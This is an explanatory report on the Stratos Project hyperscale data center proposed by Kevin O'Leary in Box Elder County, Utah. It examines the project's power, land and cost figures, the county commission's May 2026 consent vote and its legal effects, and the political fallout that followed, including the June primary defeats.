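# The Box Elder County vote on Kevin O'Leary's Utah data center, and Reason's argument about the backlash

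## What is the Stratos Project, and who is behind it?

The Stratos Project is a proposed data center and power complex in Hansel Valley, a stretch of high desert just north of the Great Salt Lake in Box Elder County, Utah. Its best-known backer is Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian businessman and an investor on the television show *Shark Tank*. On May 4, 2026, the three county commissioners voted unanimously to let the project go forward while hundreds of people protested at the meeting. A video by the media outlet More Perfect Union drew national attention to the scene. Three days after the vote, Christian Britschgi of the magazine Reason used it as an example to argue that hatred of data centers keeps growing, although they do little harm to their neighbors and matter greatly to the economy. How well his argument fits Utah depends largely on what the developers plan to build there, and published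 descriptions of the project differ on some basic points, including the cost.

### What a hyperscale data center does

A data center is a building full of servers, the computers that store files and run programs for users elsewhere. Hyperscale data centers are the biggest ones, built for cloud computing or AI. The industry sizes data centers by the electric power they need, because power limits how much computing a site can do at once. Deseret News (2026) gives the usual threshold for "hyperscale" as more than 100 megawatts. Floor space is a poor guide to size because some servers are packed much more densely than others. Vijay Gadepally of MIT Lincoln Laboratory told the radio program On Point, in *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center*, that AI servers can be five to ten times as dense as traditional cloud servers. Almost all of the electricity becomes heat, so the power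 figure is also a rough measure of how much cooling the site needs.

Megawatts and gigawatts measure the rate at which energy is produced or used. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, and Utah draws about 4 gigawatts on average. The amount of energy is the rate multiplied by time, so one gigawatt sustained for an hour is one gigawatt-hour, and 1,000 gigawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour. News reports on the project often confuse the rate with the amount, as when they give Utah's use as 4 gigawatts "over the course of a year."

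Protesters each paid a $15 fee to object to moving 1,900 acre-feet of water, about 619 million gallons, from a ranch to the data center, according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026). An acre-foot is the volume that covers an acre to a depth of one foot, or about 325,851 gallons.

An externality is a harm or benefit to people who are not party to a transaction. Greg Pirio, who lives 150 yards from a data center in Sterling, Virginia, told On Point that he hears its gas turbines when he wakes at night and has trouble getting back to sleep. His lost sleep is an externality because he neither runs the data center nor buys anything from it. A moratorium is a temporary legal halt to new approvals or construction. Box Elder County adopted a 180-day moratorium in June 2026, as Vandenack (2026) noted in *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*.

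### The site

Leia Larsen, who covers water and land use for the Salt Lake Tribune, described Hansel Valley to On Point as a place of pronghorn, migrating birds, some ranches "and not a whole lot else." There is little water for irrigated farming, so the ranchers mostly graze livestock. The Ruby Pipeline, which carries natural gas 680 miles across the West from Wyoming, runs through the valley. State officials also liked the nearby fiber-optic networks and the supply of educated workers, according to *5 things to know about MIDA* (Knox and Cabrera, 2026).

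MIDA is the Military Installation Development Authority, a state body that promotes development with a military purpose. On April 24, 2026 its board created the Stratos project area, meaning the land it designates for the development. KPCW's *MIDA, 'Shark Tank' Kevin O'Leary announce new data center project area* (2026) listed 40,000 acres of private land, 1,200 acres of military and state land, and part of the Utah Test and Training Range, a military range. The private land lies in three separate swaths. (In June O'Leary agreed to drop about 20,000 acres, as KPCW reported in *Kevin O'Leary to scale back Utah project* (2026).)

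The original project area was 40,000 acres, or 62.5 square miles, which is about 2.7 times the land area of Manhattan and close to the size of Washington, D.C. The Utah Governor's Office writes in *Frequently Asked Questions Stratos Project Area* that the data center will take up "a fraction" of the area, that most of the land will stay undeveloped, and that grazing can continue on much of it. It puts the nearest data center building about 10 miles from the lake. On Point's host told listeners that the data center "will cover 40,000 acres," but nobody has proposed that.

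The office does not say how large the fraction is, but development standards in the April board packet of MIDA (2026) allow a rough guess. The typical minimum parcel is 10 to 40 acres for each hyperscale building site and 25 to 100 acres for each power plant. At the top of that range, the 15 power plants in the current design would take up 1,500 acres, or just under 4 percent of the original area. The data center buildings would need more land, and the developers could ask for bigger parcels. Solar panels would need far more room than gas plants.

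Besides servers, the same standards allow small nuclear reactors (if federal and state regulators agree), battery storage, weapons and aerospace manufacturing, and mineral extraction in the industrial zone. A second zone allows homes, restaurants and lodging.

### The design, and how much power it needs

The fullest public description of the design is an application that an O'Leary company filed in October 2026 to change the use of a water right. Mejia (2026), in *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center*, reported that the application describes eleven clusters of data center buildings and a 7.5-gigawatt gas-fired power station divided into fifteen 500-megawatt blocks. The master plan by the architecture firm Gensler has six clusters, along with solar arrays and a "mixed-use innovation district," according to Dezeen's *Stratos Hyperscale Data Center by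 Gensler*. The type of power plant is also unsettled. Mejia's account of the filing describes combined-cycle plants, which burn gas in one turbine and use the exhaust heat to make steam for a second. An engineering report inside the same filing specifies reciprocating engines, which drive pistons like a car engine. The choice affects the project's water needs because steam plants usually use a lot of water.

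All of this electricity would be generated on site instead of bought from the public grid. The developers publicly argue that the project would therefore put no strain on Utah's existing supply. Speed is another reason to generate power on site. Gadepally said a grid connection can take three to seven years, while data center builders want tenants in place a year and a half to two years after breaking ground.

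Officials have given inconsistent descriptions of the fuel. Larsen said that one MIDA official had promised a plant running entirely on natural gas, while O'Leary and Governor Spencer Cox said renewables might be added. In October Paul Palandjian, the chief executive of O'Leary's company, said the project would add other energy sources over time. Vandenack (2026), in *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*, reported his statement and a new limit of 1.5 gigawatts on the first phase.

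Sources usually give the project's total capacity as either 7.5 or 9 gigawatts. MIDA's press release, which Utah Business published, gives "up to approximately 7.5 gigawatts." KPCW reported that the development agreement between MIDA and the developer calls for about 3 gigawatts in the first phase and 9 in all. The October filing uses 7.5, and people involved in the project still speak of up to 9 in the long run. In December 2026, Vandenack gave the capacity as "7.5 megawatts," a misprint that makes it a thousand times too small. The county ordinance described in the same article would class a data center of that size as small.

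Generating 9 gigawatts nonstop for a year would produce about 79 terawatt-hours. Utah uses about 35 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 4 gigawatts.

| | Power (gigawatts) | Energy over a full year (terawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's 48 operating data centers | 0.92 | 8 |
| Stratos, first phase, October 2026 plan | 1.5 | 13 |
| Stratos, first phase, April 2026 agreement | 3 | 26 |
| All of Utah, average | about 4 | about 35 |
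| Stratos, full size, lower figure | 7.5 | 66 |
| Stratos, full size, higher figure | 9 | 79 |

The claim that the project would use "more than double" the state's electricity is correct for 9 gigawatts, and "almost twice" is correct for 7.5. Both assume that every generator runs at full capacity all year, which would not happen. A campus without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance, and its servers will not always be fully loaded. Ubergizmo (2026) rightly warns that capacity and actual use differ. However, it compares the project with a forecast of 27.7 terawatt-hours of Utah sales in 2026, which covers only one utility, PacifiCorp, and so leaves out part of the state's demand. Even if the generators ran at half capacity on average, the 9-gigawatt version would use more electricity than all of Utah does now.

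### The price and the missing tenant

At the press conference after the county vote, O'Leary's spokesman Casey Hill estimated that the overall project would cost $1 billion, according to Vandenack (2026) in *Box Elder County commissioners OK controversial data center proposal*. A week later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put the cost at $100 billion in *Shark Tank's Kevin O'Leary wants to build a massive $100 billion data center*, without saying where the figure came from.

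The $1 billion figure cannot be right for the project as described. Meta is investing more than $1.5 billion in a single data center campus at Eagle Mountain, Utah, which has no multi-gigawatt power station attached. O'Leary's sister project in Alberta, Canada, is priced at $70 billion for 7.5 gigawatts, or about $9.3 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the Utah project would cost between $70 billion and $84 billion, and $1 billion would buy roughly a tenth of a gigawatt. Hill may have been referring to an early stage of the project. The $100 billion figure is the right order of magnitude, though it is not a budget.

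The planned 9-gigawatt project has land and some approvals, but nobody has publicly named a tenant, the company that would fill the buildings with servers and pay to use them. Data Center Frontier's *Utah's Wonder Valley and the Industrialization of AI Infrastructure* pointed this out in the spring of 2026, adding that developers often line up land and power first and announce customers later. Palandjian's October account of the work under way covered infrastructure, gas supply and power generation, but named no customer. The lack of a tenant matters more at this size, because even a 1.5-gigawatt first phase is larger than all of Utah's operating data centers combined, and lenders will want to know who will pay for it. When a Trump-branded data center project stalled in April 2026, Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026) listed the lack of a confirmed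 anchor tenant among its problems and called such a tenant "widely seen as essential."

### O'Leary Digital

O'Leary made his fortune in software. He cofounded the Canadian company SoftKey in 1986, and the toymaker Mattel bought it, by then renamed, for $4.2 billion in 1999. Mattel's sales soon fell, and O'Leary lost his job there. He is now chairman of O'Leary Digital, the company leading the Stratos Project. Palandjian is the company's co-founder and chief executive. Its subsidiary, O'Leary Digital Utah Development Company, is the formal developer and markets the project as "Wonder Valley," the name O'Leary also uses in Alberta. In February 2026, O'Leary Digital formed a joint venture with West GenCo, a new energy developer that handles permits and dealings with state regulators.

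The company's plan depends on ranchers selling or leasing their land. Palandjian said in *Amid backlash, O'Leary Digital CEO defends Box Elder County data center project* (Vandenack, 2026) that every landowner in the project area had signed a letter of support. Draft minutes of the April 24 board meeting of MIDA (2026) also record signed consent from all of them. Not every landowner who signed was enthusiastic. Tim Munns, who has land in the project, told the county commission that he had first considered whether anyone could still stop it. He said that by then "this turkey was cooked," and he chose to be involved.

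### MIDA and the defense purpose

Utah's legislature created MIDA in 2007, a few years after Hill Air Force Base, a large employer in northern Utah, survived a national round of base closures. MIDA was meant to support the bases by developing underused military land with private companies. It can issue bonds, levy taxes and decide land use inside its project areas, much as a city can. The governor appoints five of the board's seven voting members, and the president of the state Senate and the speaker of the House appoint one each. The Senate president, Stuart Adams, chairs the board.

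MIDA presents the Stratos Project as a matter of national security. Paul Morris, its executive director, said after the county vote that a senior Air Force official had asked MIDA to help find a site in Utah for a hyperscale data center, citing an executive order by President Trump. Morris said some of the users would directly benefit national defense, but would not name them. Palandjian argues more specifically that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies buy computing from the same large cloud companies as everyone else, so more capacity in the United States helps them too. That is plausible, but it would apply equally to almost any large data center in the country.

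A second account of how MIDA got involved comes from Morris, who told the county commissioners in April that the governor's economic development office had referred the project to MIDA in January after recognizing a military use for it. The two accounts can both be true, but neither includes the date of the Air Force request, so it is unclear whether the military need or the developer's proposal came first. At the April board meeting, a representative of Hill Air Force Base spoke of benefits to the base, but the only one specified in the minutes is faster replacement of old buildings.

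Larsen called MIDA's ties to the military "tangential at best" and pointed to its work on a luxury ski resort. That may be a little harsh, since the resort's Grand Hyatt sets aside 100 of its 381 rooms at special rates for active and retired service members. But the resort does show how loosely MIDA can interpret its military purpose.

O'Leary Digital does the design and engineering. In July Palandjian told The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) that MIDA was "standing by" in the meantime. MIDA supplies the legal framework. Its standards serve as the land-use code for the project area, and a review committee under its executive director checks site plans against them. MIDA could not put the project area into effect without Box Elder County's consent.

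## How did the county commission come to approve it, and what did the vote decide?

O'Leary had been talking with Utah's elected leaders for more than two months by the time MIDA needed Box Elder County's consent. The governor's schedule shows talks as early as January 8, according to KUER's *Box Elder's commissioners felt their hands were tied* (2026). The county commissioners got their first briefing on March 25 and voted yes on May 4.

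### From the first briefing to a postponed vote

Lee Perry, one of the three commissioners, told KUER that they were the last to know. He said they had heard rumors but thought them impossible until a landowner called near the end of March to say he had a deal. Lynette Crockett, the county's spokesperson, gave a similar account in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Box Elder County planner said data center project seemed like 'done deal'* (2026). She said that state officials, the developer and the landowners had been talking for months by March 25, and that the commissioners complained at the briefing about coming in so late. They objected to the timing and the secrecy, she said, not to the project itself.

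The records support only part of this. Carlisle (2026) reported in *County commissioners had two meetings about Stratos data center* that a MIDA employee emailed the commissioners on March 26, and that they met twice about the project before the public heard of it. The commissioners learned of the project after the state, the developer and the landowners did, but the proposal did not appear on a public agenda until April 17, more than three weeks after the first briefing.

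The county was also bargaining over money before its first public meeting on the project. On April 20, county attorney Anne Hansen asked MIDA for $16.2 million up front, according to emails The Salt Lake Tribune obtained through a records request (*Box Elder County wanted data center project money up front*, 2026). More than $14 million of that was for public safety, including eight sheriff's deputies, six emergency medical technicians and sixteen firefighters. Hansen expected 4,000 to 5,000 construction workers to arrive about three years before any meaningful revenue. Paul Morris, MIDA's executive director, replied that this was several million dollars more than the developer had expected. He proposed three yearly payments of $5.4 million, starting with the first building permit. The developer then wanted the county to repay the money from future revenue, but dropped that demand after more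 negotiation.

On its April 22 agenda, Box Elder County (2026) scheduled two minutes for the agreement with MIDA, starting at 11:46 a.m., and then two for the consent resolution. The times were estimates, and a write-off of old fire bills also got two minutes. The agenda included a public comment period, with three minutes for each speaker. That was the only formal public comment before the vote, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Silenced voices, double standards* (2026), and many residents said afterward that they had not known about the project at the time.

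The commission left both items undecided. On April 23, Box Elder County called a special meeting for 5 p.m. the next day, then canceled it. At 4:12 p.m. on Friday, April 24, the county announced another for 10 a.m. on Monday.

MIDA's board moved faster, taking five unanimous votes on the Stratos Project in about an hour on the morning of April 24, according to its draft minutes. The board adopted the project area plan, the development standards, a development agreement with O'Leary's company, a low tax on energy and the agreement with the county. O'Leary told the board that Utah's ability to move quickly had made the project possible.

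More than 80 people came to the county's Monday meeting, where the commissioners took no public comment and postponed the vote by one week. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Box Elder County delays vote on hyperscale data center* (2026) reported that state leaders had wanted a fast decision. Tyler Vincent, who chairs the commission, said it was frustrating that "we're brought this in the last hour, and we're expected to hurry," according to New Lines Magazine's *The AI Boom Sparks a Rural Rebellion in Utah*. The first briefing had taken place 33 days earlier, though the commissioners may have seen the detailed terms much later. They had hired a Salt Lake City law firm to help with the agreement, FOX 13 noted. Three days after the meeting, Governor Cox defended the pace, telling a reporter, "I'm so tired of our country taking years to get stuff done."

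### The meeting of May 4

The county moved the next meeting to its fairgrounds in Tremonton to fit a larger crowd. Cabrera's *Hundreds cry out as Box Elder commissioners wave in massive data center* reported that about 1,100 people filled the fine arts building after a rally outside. Common Dreams' *'Shame! Shame! Shame!'* (2026) put the crowd at about 500. The higher figure is probably more accurate because Cabrera covered the event in person. KVNU reported that sheriff's deputies and state troopers were present.

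Box Elder County's agenda listed a commissioners' discussion and the two resolutions, but no public comment. The crowd booed as soon as the meeting began. Vincent read a statement in favor of the project, a manager from the local water conservancy district said the community did not rely on the water in question, and a lawyer hired by the county described the expected revenue. The audience jeered all three, according to KIVI's *Utah's Box Elder County Commission votes to allow controversial data center*. Some people shouted that they wanted to speak, and Commissioner Boyd Bingham told them, "For hell's sake, grow up."

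After about half an hour, the commissioners walked out and continued the meeting in a small side room closed to the public. They passed both resolutions there 3 to 0, while the crowd watched on a screen in the main room. By Cabrera's account, nobody had removed any of the hecklers. Clearing the room or calling a recess might have kept the vote in front of the public, but either could have gone badly with a crowd that size.

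### What the two resolutions did

In Resolution 26-11, the county consented to including private land in the Stratos project area. In Resolution 26-12, it approved an interlocal agreement (a contract between two public bodies) with MIDA. The agreement covers local services, development standards and the division of tax revenue.

The second resolution did not authorize construction, though some news reports made it sound like a building permit. Utah Public Radio's *Box Elder County approved the largest data center in the country* wrongly said it let MIDA "begin construction." A month later, a MIDA spokesperson pointed out that the developer had not yet submitted a development plan. Perry called the vote the beginning of the process, which was true of the state permits.

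The vote did, however, end most of the county's authority over the land. Under section 63H-1-401 of the Utah Code, as published by FindLaw, MIDA may add private land in an unincorporated area only if the county passes a resolution consenting to it. The same section makes that consent irrevocable and lets MIDA rely on it when signing contracts and issuing bonds. Once the land is inside a project area, county ordinances on land use, health and business licenses no longer apply to it, according to the Utah Code's *Authority Creation and Powers*. The county can still influence the project through the interlocal agreement, its recommendations for the review committee and the public comment periods for state permits.

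That makes the conditions in the agreements important. Utah Public Radio and Cabrera reported these:

- a noise limit of 55 decibels, a little quieter than normal conversation, for both the data center and the power plant
- limits on building height, and compliance with dark-sky rules on outdoor lighting
- protections for farming on the surrounding land
- assurances on public safety
- a place for the county and a local landowner on the body that reviews the project.

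The developer also has to pay for public infrastructure, and it committed to the $16.2 million for county services. The county recommends every member of the review committee except the chair, so the members it recommends could outvote the chair. But MIDA's board, not the committee, approves each phase of the master plan.

It is hard to tell how much the one-week delay added to these terms. MIDA's minutes show that the development agreement already had provisions on noise and dark skies on April 24, ten days before the county voted.

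The developer still needed several state approvals. The Utah Governor's Office lists these agencies:

| State agency | What it reviews | Public comment |
|---|---|---|
| Division of Air Quality | Emissions, and the equipment needed to control them | 30 days, plus a hearing on request |
| Division of Water Rights | Moving existing water rights to the project | 20 days |
| Division of Water Quality | Discharges to surface water and groundwater | Public notice, depending on the permit |
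| Division of Drinking Water | Drinking water systems, and their separation from cooling water | None listed |
| Division of Wildlife Resources | Effects on wildlife; it can only make recommendations | None listed |

On the day of the vote, the state had not received an air quality application. A water application was already pending and had drawn more than 1,800 protests and letters of concern. The commissioners said an engineering review would follow the air permit, and Cabrera reported that such reviews usually take 150 to 200 days. The developers promised a full environmental study but gave no date for it.

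### Why the commissioners voted yes

The commissioners gave several reasons for approving the project. Vincent spoke of jobs and national security. Moilanen (2026) reported in *At contentious meeting, Box Elder County OKs massive data center project* that he also defended the landowners, saying "everybody has property rights" and can do what they like with their land. Perry stressed that the land was private and unzoned, which meant the county had no rules on what people could build there. According to Common Dreams, the commissioners said air and water quality were not factors in their vote. Bingham said other agencies would deal with many of those concerns.

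One of them also told the crowd that no commissioner or other elected county official would benefit from the project, financially or otherwise. Moilanen attributes the statement to Perry and Utah Public Radio to Vincent.

Perry's main argument for voting yes was that the county could not stop the project anyway. He told KUER that the buyers had the private land and its water rights under contract, and that no zoning blocked the project. Without MIDA, he said, they could hand their plans to the county's building official, who would have 21 days to decide and could reject them only if the building was unsafe. The county would then get no fire trucks, no noise limit and no extra tax revenue. By voting yes, Perry said, he got the county "a seat at the table." Bingham also argued at the meeting that the project could go ahead by other means if he voted no.

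### Could they have refused?

The commissioners could have refused to let MIDA take over the land. State law required the county's consent, as it does for any public or private land in an unincorporated area, and a no vote would have kept all 40,000 acres of private land out of the project area. Cabrera writes that MIDA needed the approval because the land was private and had no zoning, but the zoning made no difference.

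Perry's argument is about what would have happened if the county had voted no. The lack of zoning left the county with few ways to block a builder, but O'Leary would have had to build without MIDA's help. The county's vote was the last step MIDA needed before it could offer him financial incentives, according to the Tribune. These included a rebate of property tax on equipment, New Lines Magazine reported, and servers make up much of the cost of a data center. Without the incentives, he might have gone ahead anyway or taken the project to another state. His company's agreement to pay the $16.2 million without reimbursement suggests that the county's consent was valuable to him.

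The county could also have tried to zone the land. The April 22 agenda, which allotted four minutes to the Stratos Project, also listed two ordinances to rezone other unzoned land. Zoning Hansel Valley would have been much harder, because the ranchers there wanted to sell and the developer could have tried to file plans first. Still, the 21-day period starts only when someone submits building plans, and nobody had plans for a campus of this size ready in May. The commissioners probably had time to get legal advice and hold a hearing.

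Waiting would also have left the commissioners free to decide either way later. They could have reversed a no vote at a later meeting, but state law made the yes vote permanent.

The strongest point in the commissioners' favor is that the state might have pushed the project through without them. The governor, the state Senate president and the House speaker had all been in talks with the developer, and the legislature can override a county. Marcus Wager, the county's senior planner, wrote in an email the day after the vote that the project felt like "a 'we can do this with or without you' kind of thing." He thought it would have gone ahead whatever the zoning was. If he was right, a no vote might have lost the county its conditions without stopping the project. However, nobody in the state government is on record threatening to override the county, and the commissioners gave up their only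 veto without finding out whether the state would have done so.

### The complaint about process

Many opponents were angry about how the county made the decision as well as about the project. After April 22, the commission took no more spoken comments before voting. On Point recorded Vincent telling the crowd at the fairgrounds that the public comment period had already happened and referring people to the county's website. Brenna Williams, who later led a campaign for a referendum on the vote, had learned about the project only about two weeks earlier.

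The Tribune interviewed residents the morning after the vote. Kevin Ekins, who lives about 35 miles from Hansel Valley, had hoped that the week's delay meant the commissioners would slow down and listen. Christa Dangel found out about the project on the night of the vote, after the commission had approved it. Samone Swenson of Tremonton also found out then, but she thought the commissioners had made the best decision they could and was looking forward to the jobs.

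Wager wrote in his email that the county's planning department had "not been involved in the process at all." He was replying to a planning association that wanted the department to speak at a symposium about its work on the project. James Evans, a retired geosciences professor from Logan, told Cabrera that the three commissioners had had too little data and time, and that he felt sorry for them.

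The commissioners answered that they had read the public's comments. *Box Elder County commissioners OK controversial data center proposal* reports that Vincent said the county had received more than 2,500 and had given priority to the 262 from Box Elder County residents. Roughly nine in ten comments therefore came from elsewhere, which supports the commissioners' view that much of the pressure came from outside the county. The figures don't show whether residents approved of the project, because they don't separate comments for it from comments against it. The 262 are also a small sample of a county of nearly 60,000 people, many of whom had heard of the project only days before, if at all.

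Opponents have a good case here, whether or not the data center would do any harm. The commission knew about the project for 40 days but took formal spoken comment on only one of them, when few residents had heard of it. The shouting on May 4 does not excuse this, because the county had left public comment off the agenda a week earlier. But the shouting did make the meeting less useful to some residents. Tim and Arthur Douglas, who ranch near the site, told New Lines Magazine that they came for answers about the data center and found a mob instead.

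### O'Leary's claims about the protesters

On May 5 O'Leary said in a social media post that more than 90 percent of the protesters were paid to be there and had come by bus, some of them from other states. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that he offered no evidence. According to the Business Insider story *Kevin O'Leary says opponents of his Utah data center are 'professional protesters'*, he also called them "professional protesters" and suggested that AI was amplifying some of the opposition.

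The reporting from the fairgrounds does not fit the first claim. Journalists interviewed people from Thatcher, Brigham City, Logan, Ogden, Salt Lake City, Sandy and Draper, all in Utah. Many lived outside Box Elder County, and one had driven more than an hour to attend. Indivisible Ogden, an activist group, helped organize the demonstration. None of this is evidence that anyone was paid, and Utahns outside the county also have an interest in the Great Salt Lake.

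On May 11, O'Leary accused two Utah organizations, the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and the consulting firm Elevate Strategies, of working for the Chinese Communist Party. He said nonprofit tax forms would support his claim. FOX 13 found that the nonprofit's latest form showed under $200,000 in annual expenses. In another video that month, O'Leary used a graphic from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, to argue that foreign influence was driving the opposition.

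Fox Business, which had aired the accusation, corrected it on June 26. Its anchor said O'Leary now acknowledged he had no evidence that China funded the two organizations or three people he had accused (Media Matters, 2026). The organizations sued him for defamation, alleging a smear campaign across at least ten media appearances (Fortune, 2026).

The claim about AI has slightly more support, at least nationally. Graphika, a social media analysis company, tracked opposition to data centers for a year and found no organized foreign campaign, with two exceptions. One was a network of accounts that used AI-generated avatars, according to *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. That finding is about social media accounts and doesn't explain why people filled a room in Tremonton.

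### The More Perfect Union video

More Perfect Union, a progressive media outlet, posted its video of the meeting on X on May 5. In it, a man shouts at the commissioners, "It's false. This is not real information," and the crowd chants "shame." The outlet wrote that a county commission had approved O'Leary's "massive data center," that it would cover 40,000 acres, or 2.5 times the size of Manhattan, and that hundreds of locals had opposed it. Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026) reproduced the post and opened with the shouting man.

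The anger in the clip was real, but the post's text is misleading in two ways. The 40,000 acres are the whole project area, which the county consented to without approving any building. "Locals" is also a loose description of a crowd that came from across northern Utah. The text leaves out the conditions the county had negotiated, and it doesn't mention that there was no public comment period, which would have helped explain why people were shouting. By Moilanen's account, the chant started after the commissioners had left the room, so much of it was directed at a screen.

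It is unclear how far the video spread, since Reason gives no view count. CNN and Common Dreams also covered the meeting for national audiences that week, so the video was only one way people outside Utah heard about the meeting.

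## What has happened in Utah since the vote?

By December 2026, O'Leary had agreed to give up half of the project's land, and two of the three commissioners who approved the project had lost their primaries. Opponents had filed two lawsuits against the approvals and two more over O'Leary's remarks about opponents. The county's May 4 consent still stood, and O'Leary Digital was still designing the project.

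### Half the land, but not half the power

Stuart Adams, the state Senate president, voted for the project in April as chair of MIDA's board. In early June, about three weeks before his primary, he wrote to O'Leary to demand a 75 percent cut in the project area, from 40,000 acres to about 10,000, according to the Daily Herald's *Changing the plan* (2026). He also asked the developer to treat any excess water and dedicate it to the Great Salt Lake, be more transparent, and make stronger conservation commitments.

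O'Leary replied on June 4, agreeing to remove 19,430 acres around Locomotive Springs, next to a state waterfowl area where the flow of the springs has dropped over recent decades. He also gave up a separate 620-acre parcel, bringing the total cut to 20,050 acres and leaving 19,950 of the original 40,000. The land cut is only two thirds of what Adams requested, and the remaining area is about twice the size he asked for, although the Daily Herald reported in its headline that O'Leary had conceded to Adams's demands.

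O'Leary gave up half the project's land but kept its planned power. In October, people involved in the project were still talking about up to 9 gigawatts, the same total as in the April agreement, according to *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*. He could cut the land without cutting any generators because most of it was going to stay empty anyway. Even if each power plant in the current design took up the largest parcel that MIDA's standards describe as typical, the plants would cover only about 7.5 percent of the remaining land. The cut keeps construction away from the springs, which helps the birds somewhat, but it doesn't reduce emissions or waste heat, because those depend on how many generators and servers the developer runs.

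Governor Cox's requests affected the power plans, at least for the first phase. Palandjian, O'Leary Digital's chief executive, said in October that the company had updated its plans in response to feedback Cox gave in May. One result was a 1.5-gigawatt limit on the first phase, half of what the April agreement called for. Palandjian also promised "the most environmentally sensitive cooling technology available" and yearly public reports of how much water the project withdraws, which a new Utah law requires of data centers. The power limit doesn't cap the whole project, but it gives the state a chance to see how 1.5 gigawatts works out before the developer builds more.

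Cox also signed an executive order on how Utah evaluates data center proposals. According to News From The States, he said the order would raise the bar and noted that such projects need permits tied to air and water quality.

### The county moratorium

On June 10 the three commissioners unanimously adopted a 180-day moratorium on new data centers, and on power plants to serve them, in the parts of the county outside any city or town. The county's land-use code had no standards for data centers, and the commissioners wanted time to study whether to allow such projects there and under what rules.

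The moratorium did not apply to the Stratos Project, the data center that most of the audience had come to talk about. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Kevin O’Leary-backed data center is still coming for this Utah county* (2026), county officials explained that the May 4 agreement gave MIDA land-use authority over the project area for 50 years. The commissioners could therefore no longer pause the project.

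This time the commission took public comment, but only after it had voted. Brigette Cottam of Brigham City asked why the moratorium was coming now "instead of before, when there could have been a chance to save this place?" A moratorium in April, like the one Iron County adopted in May, might have given the commissioners six months to write rules before they had to answer MIDA. Perry had worried that the developer could file building plans for the unzoned land and force a quick decision, but in April nobody had yet filed any. The landowners might have sued over a moratorium, though, and the legislature could have overridden it.

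Other speakers were kinder to the commissioners. Shane Jenkins said he understood that they "were blindsided," but that voting for the lesser of two evils is still voting for evil. Dave Hougaard of Honeyville opposed the data center but admired the commissioners for supporting the landowners' right to sell.

The day before the meeting, the advocacy group Stewardship Utah released a poll of more than 500 registered voters in the county, more than 70 percent of whom opposed building the data center. The poll is much better evidence of local opinion than the 262 comments residents sent the county before the vote. But the Tribune reported that Box Elder Accountability Referendum, or BEAR, the main local group fighting the project, "helped circulate" the poll. If that means BEAR passed the questionnaire to its own supporters, rather than only publicizing the results, the figure is too high.

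### The June primaries

Perry and Bingham both lost in the Republican primary on June 23. Perry City Council member Nathan Tueller beat Perry by about 54 percent to 46, and Vance Smith beat Bingham by about 52 to 48, according to the unofficial returns in Utah Public Radio's *Box Elder data center campus claims two casualties*. Tueller had no opponent in November. Smith faced Alan Williams, an unaffiliated candidate who is married to Brenna Williams of BEAR.

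Adams also lost his primary, with 34.1 percent of the vote to the lawyer Stephanie Hollist's 43.1 percent and Braden Hess's 22.7 percent, according to Utah's official results, the *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers* reported that no sitting Senate president or House speaker in modern Utah history had previously lost a primary while seeking reelection. Brenna Williams said that everybody who "touched the data center" lost.

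Perry agreed with her about his own race, saying the next day that the data center vote had cost him the election. He added that he would still vote the same way, but would make state leaders explain in public why they were "forcing it down our throat."

He is probably right, partly because the margins were so small. Box Elder Republicans cast 9,428 ballots. If nearly all of them voted in the commission races, Perry lost by roughly 750 votes and Bingham by roughly 380. Perry would have won if fewer than 400 people had switched their votes, and Bingham if about 190 had, so the data center could have decided both races without being the main issue for most voters. Brandon Black, who voted in Brigham City, told Utah Public Radio that he voted against both men because of his concerns about the decision, and that they should have held some kind of ballot on it for residents.

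State Representative Karianne Lisonbee tried to use opposition to the Stratos Project in her congressional primary campaign against U.S. Representative Blake Moore. She lost by more than 13 points across the district's five counties, but won Box Elder County by 59 votes, 4,674 to 4,615. It was the only county she carried. This is what one would expect if the project moved votes, but it isn't proof, because Box Elder may differ from its neighbors in other ways.

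Opposition to the data center may not fully explain the two winners' victories. Smith announced his candidacy in January, and Tueller also decided to run months before the public heard about the project. Neither ran on a promise to stop it. Tueller even defended the commission's decision, saying that if the aim was to protect the county, "saying yes was the right thing to do." Both men said the data center had played a part in their wins, but Smith also pointed to "a pattern of behavior and history over the last few years." And if 70 percent of the county really opposed the project, many opponents must have stayed home or voted for Perry and Bingham anyway.

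Adams's defeat is harder to attribute to the data center alone. His district lies in Davis and Morgan counties, so none of his voters live in the county that would host it. Leah Murray, a political scientist at Weber State University, told KSL that voters had been annoyed with the legislature's leaders for a while, and that Adams was the incumbent they could punish for it. He had also faced criticism from both parties over claims that he influenced a new law inspired by a relative's criminal case. Matthew Burbank of the University of Utah thought the data center solidified the opposition to Adams, and that the call for a smaller footprint was inadequate and came too late.

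Elsewhere in the state the results were more mixed, as Axios' *How data centers drove votes* (2026) put it two days after the primary:

| Race | Connection to data centers | Result as of June 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Millard County commissioner Vicki Lyman | Voted for two data centers near Delta | Lost clearly |
| Beaver County commissioner Tammy Pearson | Supported geothermal power for data centers; took a donation from an O'Leary lobbyist | Narrowly behind |
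| Carbon County commissioner Larry Jensen | Praised a smaller proposal in Wellington | Behind |
| Iron County commissioner Mike Bleak | Endorsed a data center | Narrowly won |
| Ben McAdams, Democrat running for Congress | Owned stock in one of the Millard County data centers | Won |

Axios cites this, along with Lisonbee's loss, against the idea that the primary was a simple warning against data centers. The county races do little to weaken that idea. Counting Perry and Bingham, five of the six commissioners on the list had lost or were behind, and the sixth, Bleak, had an opponent who did not clearly oppose the data center in question. The exceptions are mostly races for Congress, whose members do not approve data centers. But Axios picked these races because opposition to AI might have mattered in them, so the six commissioners are not a fair sample of Utah's incumbents. Jensen's race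 also involved a private dispute over water rights. The results suggest that approving a data center was risky for a county commissioner in 2026, but they are much weaker evidence about politicians less involved in the decision.

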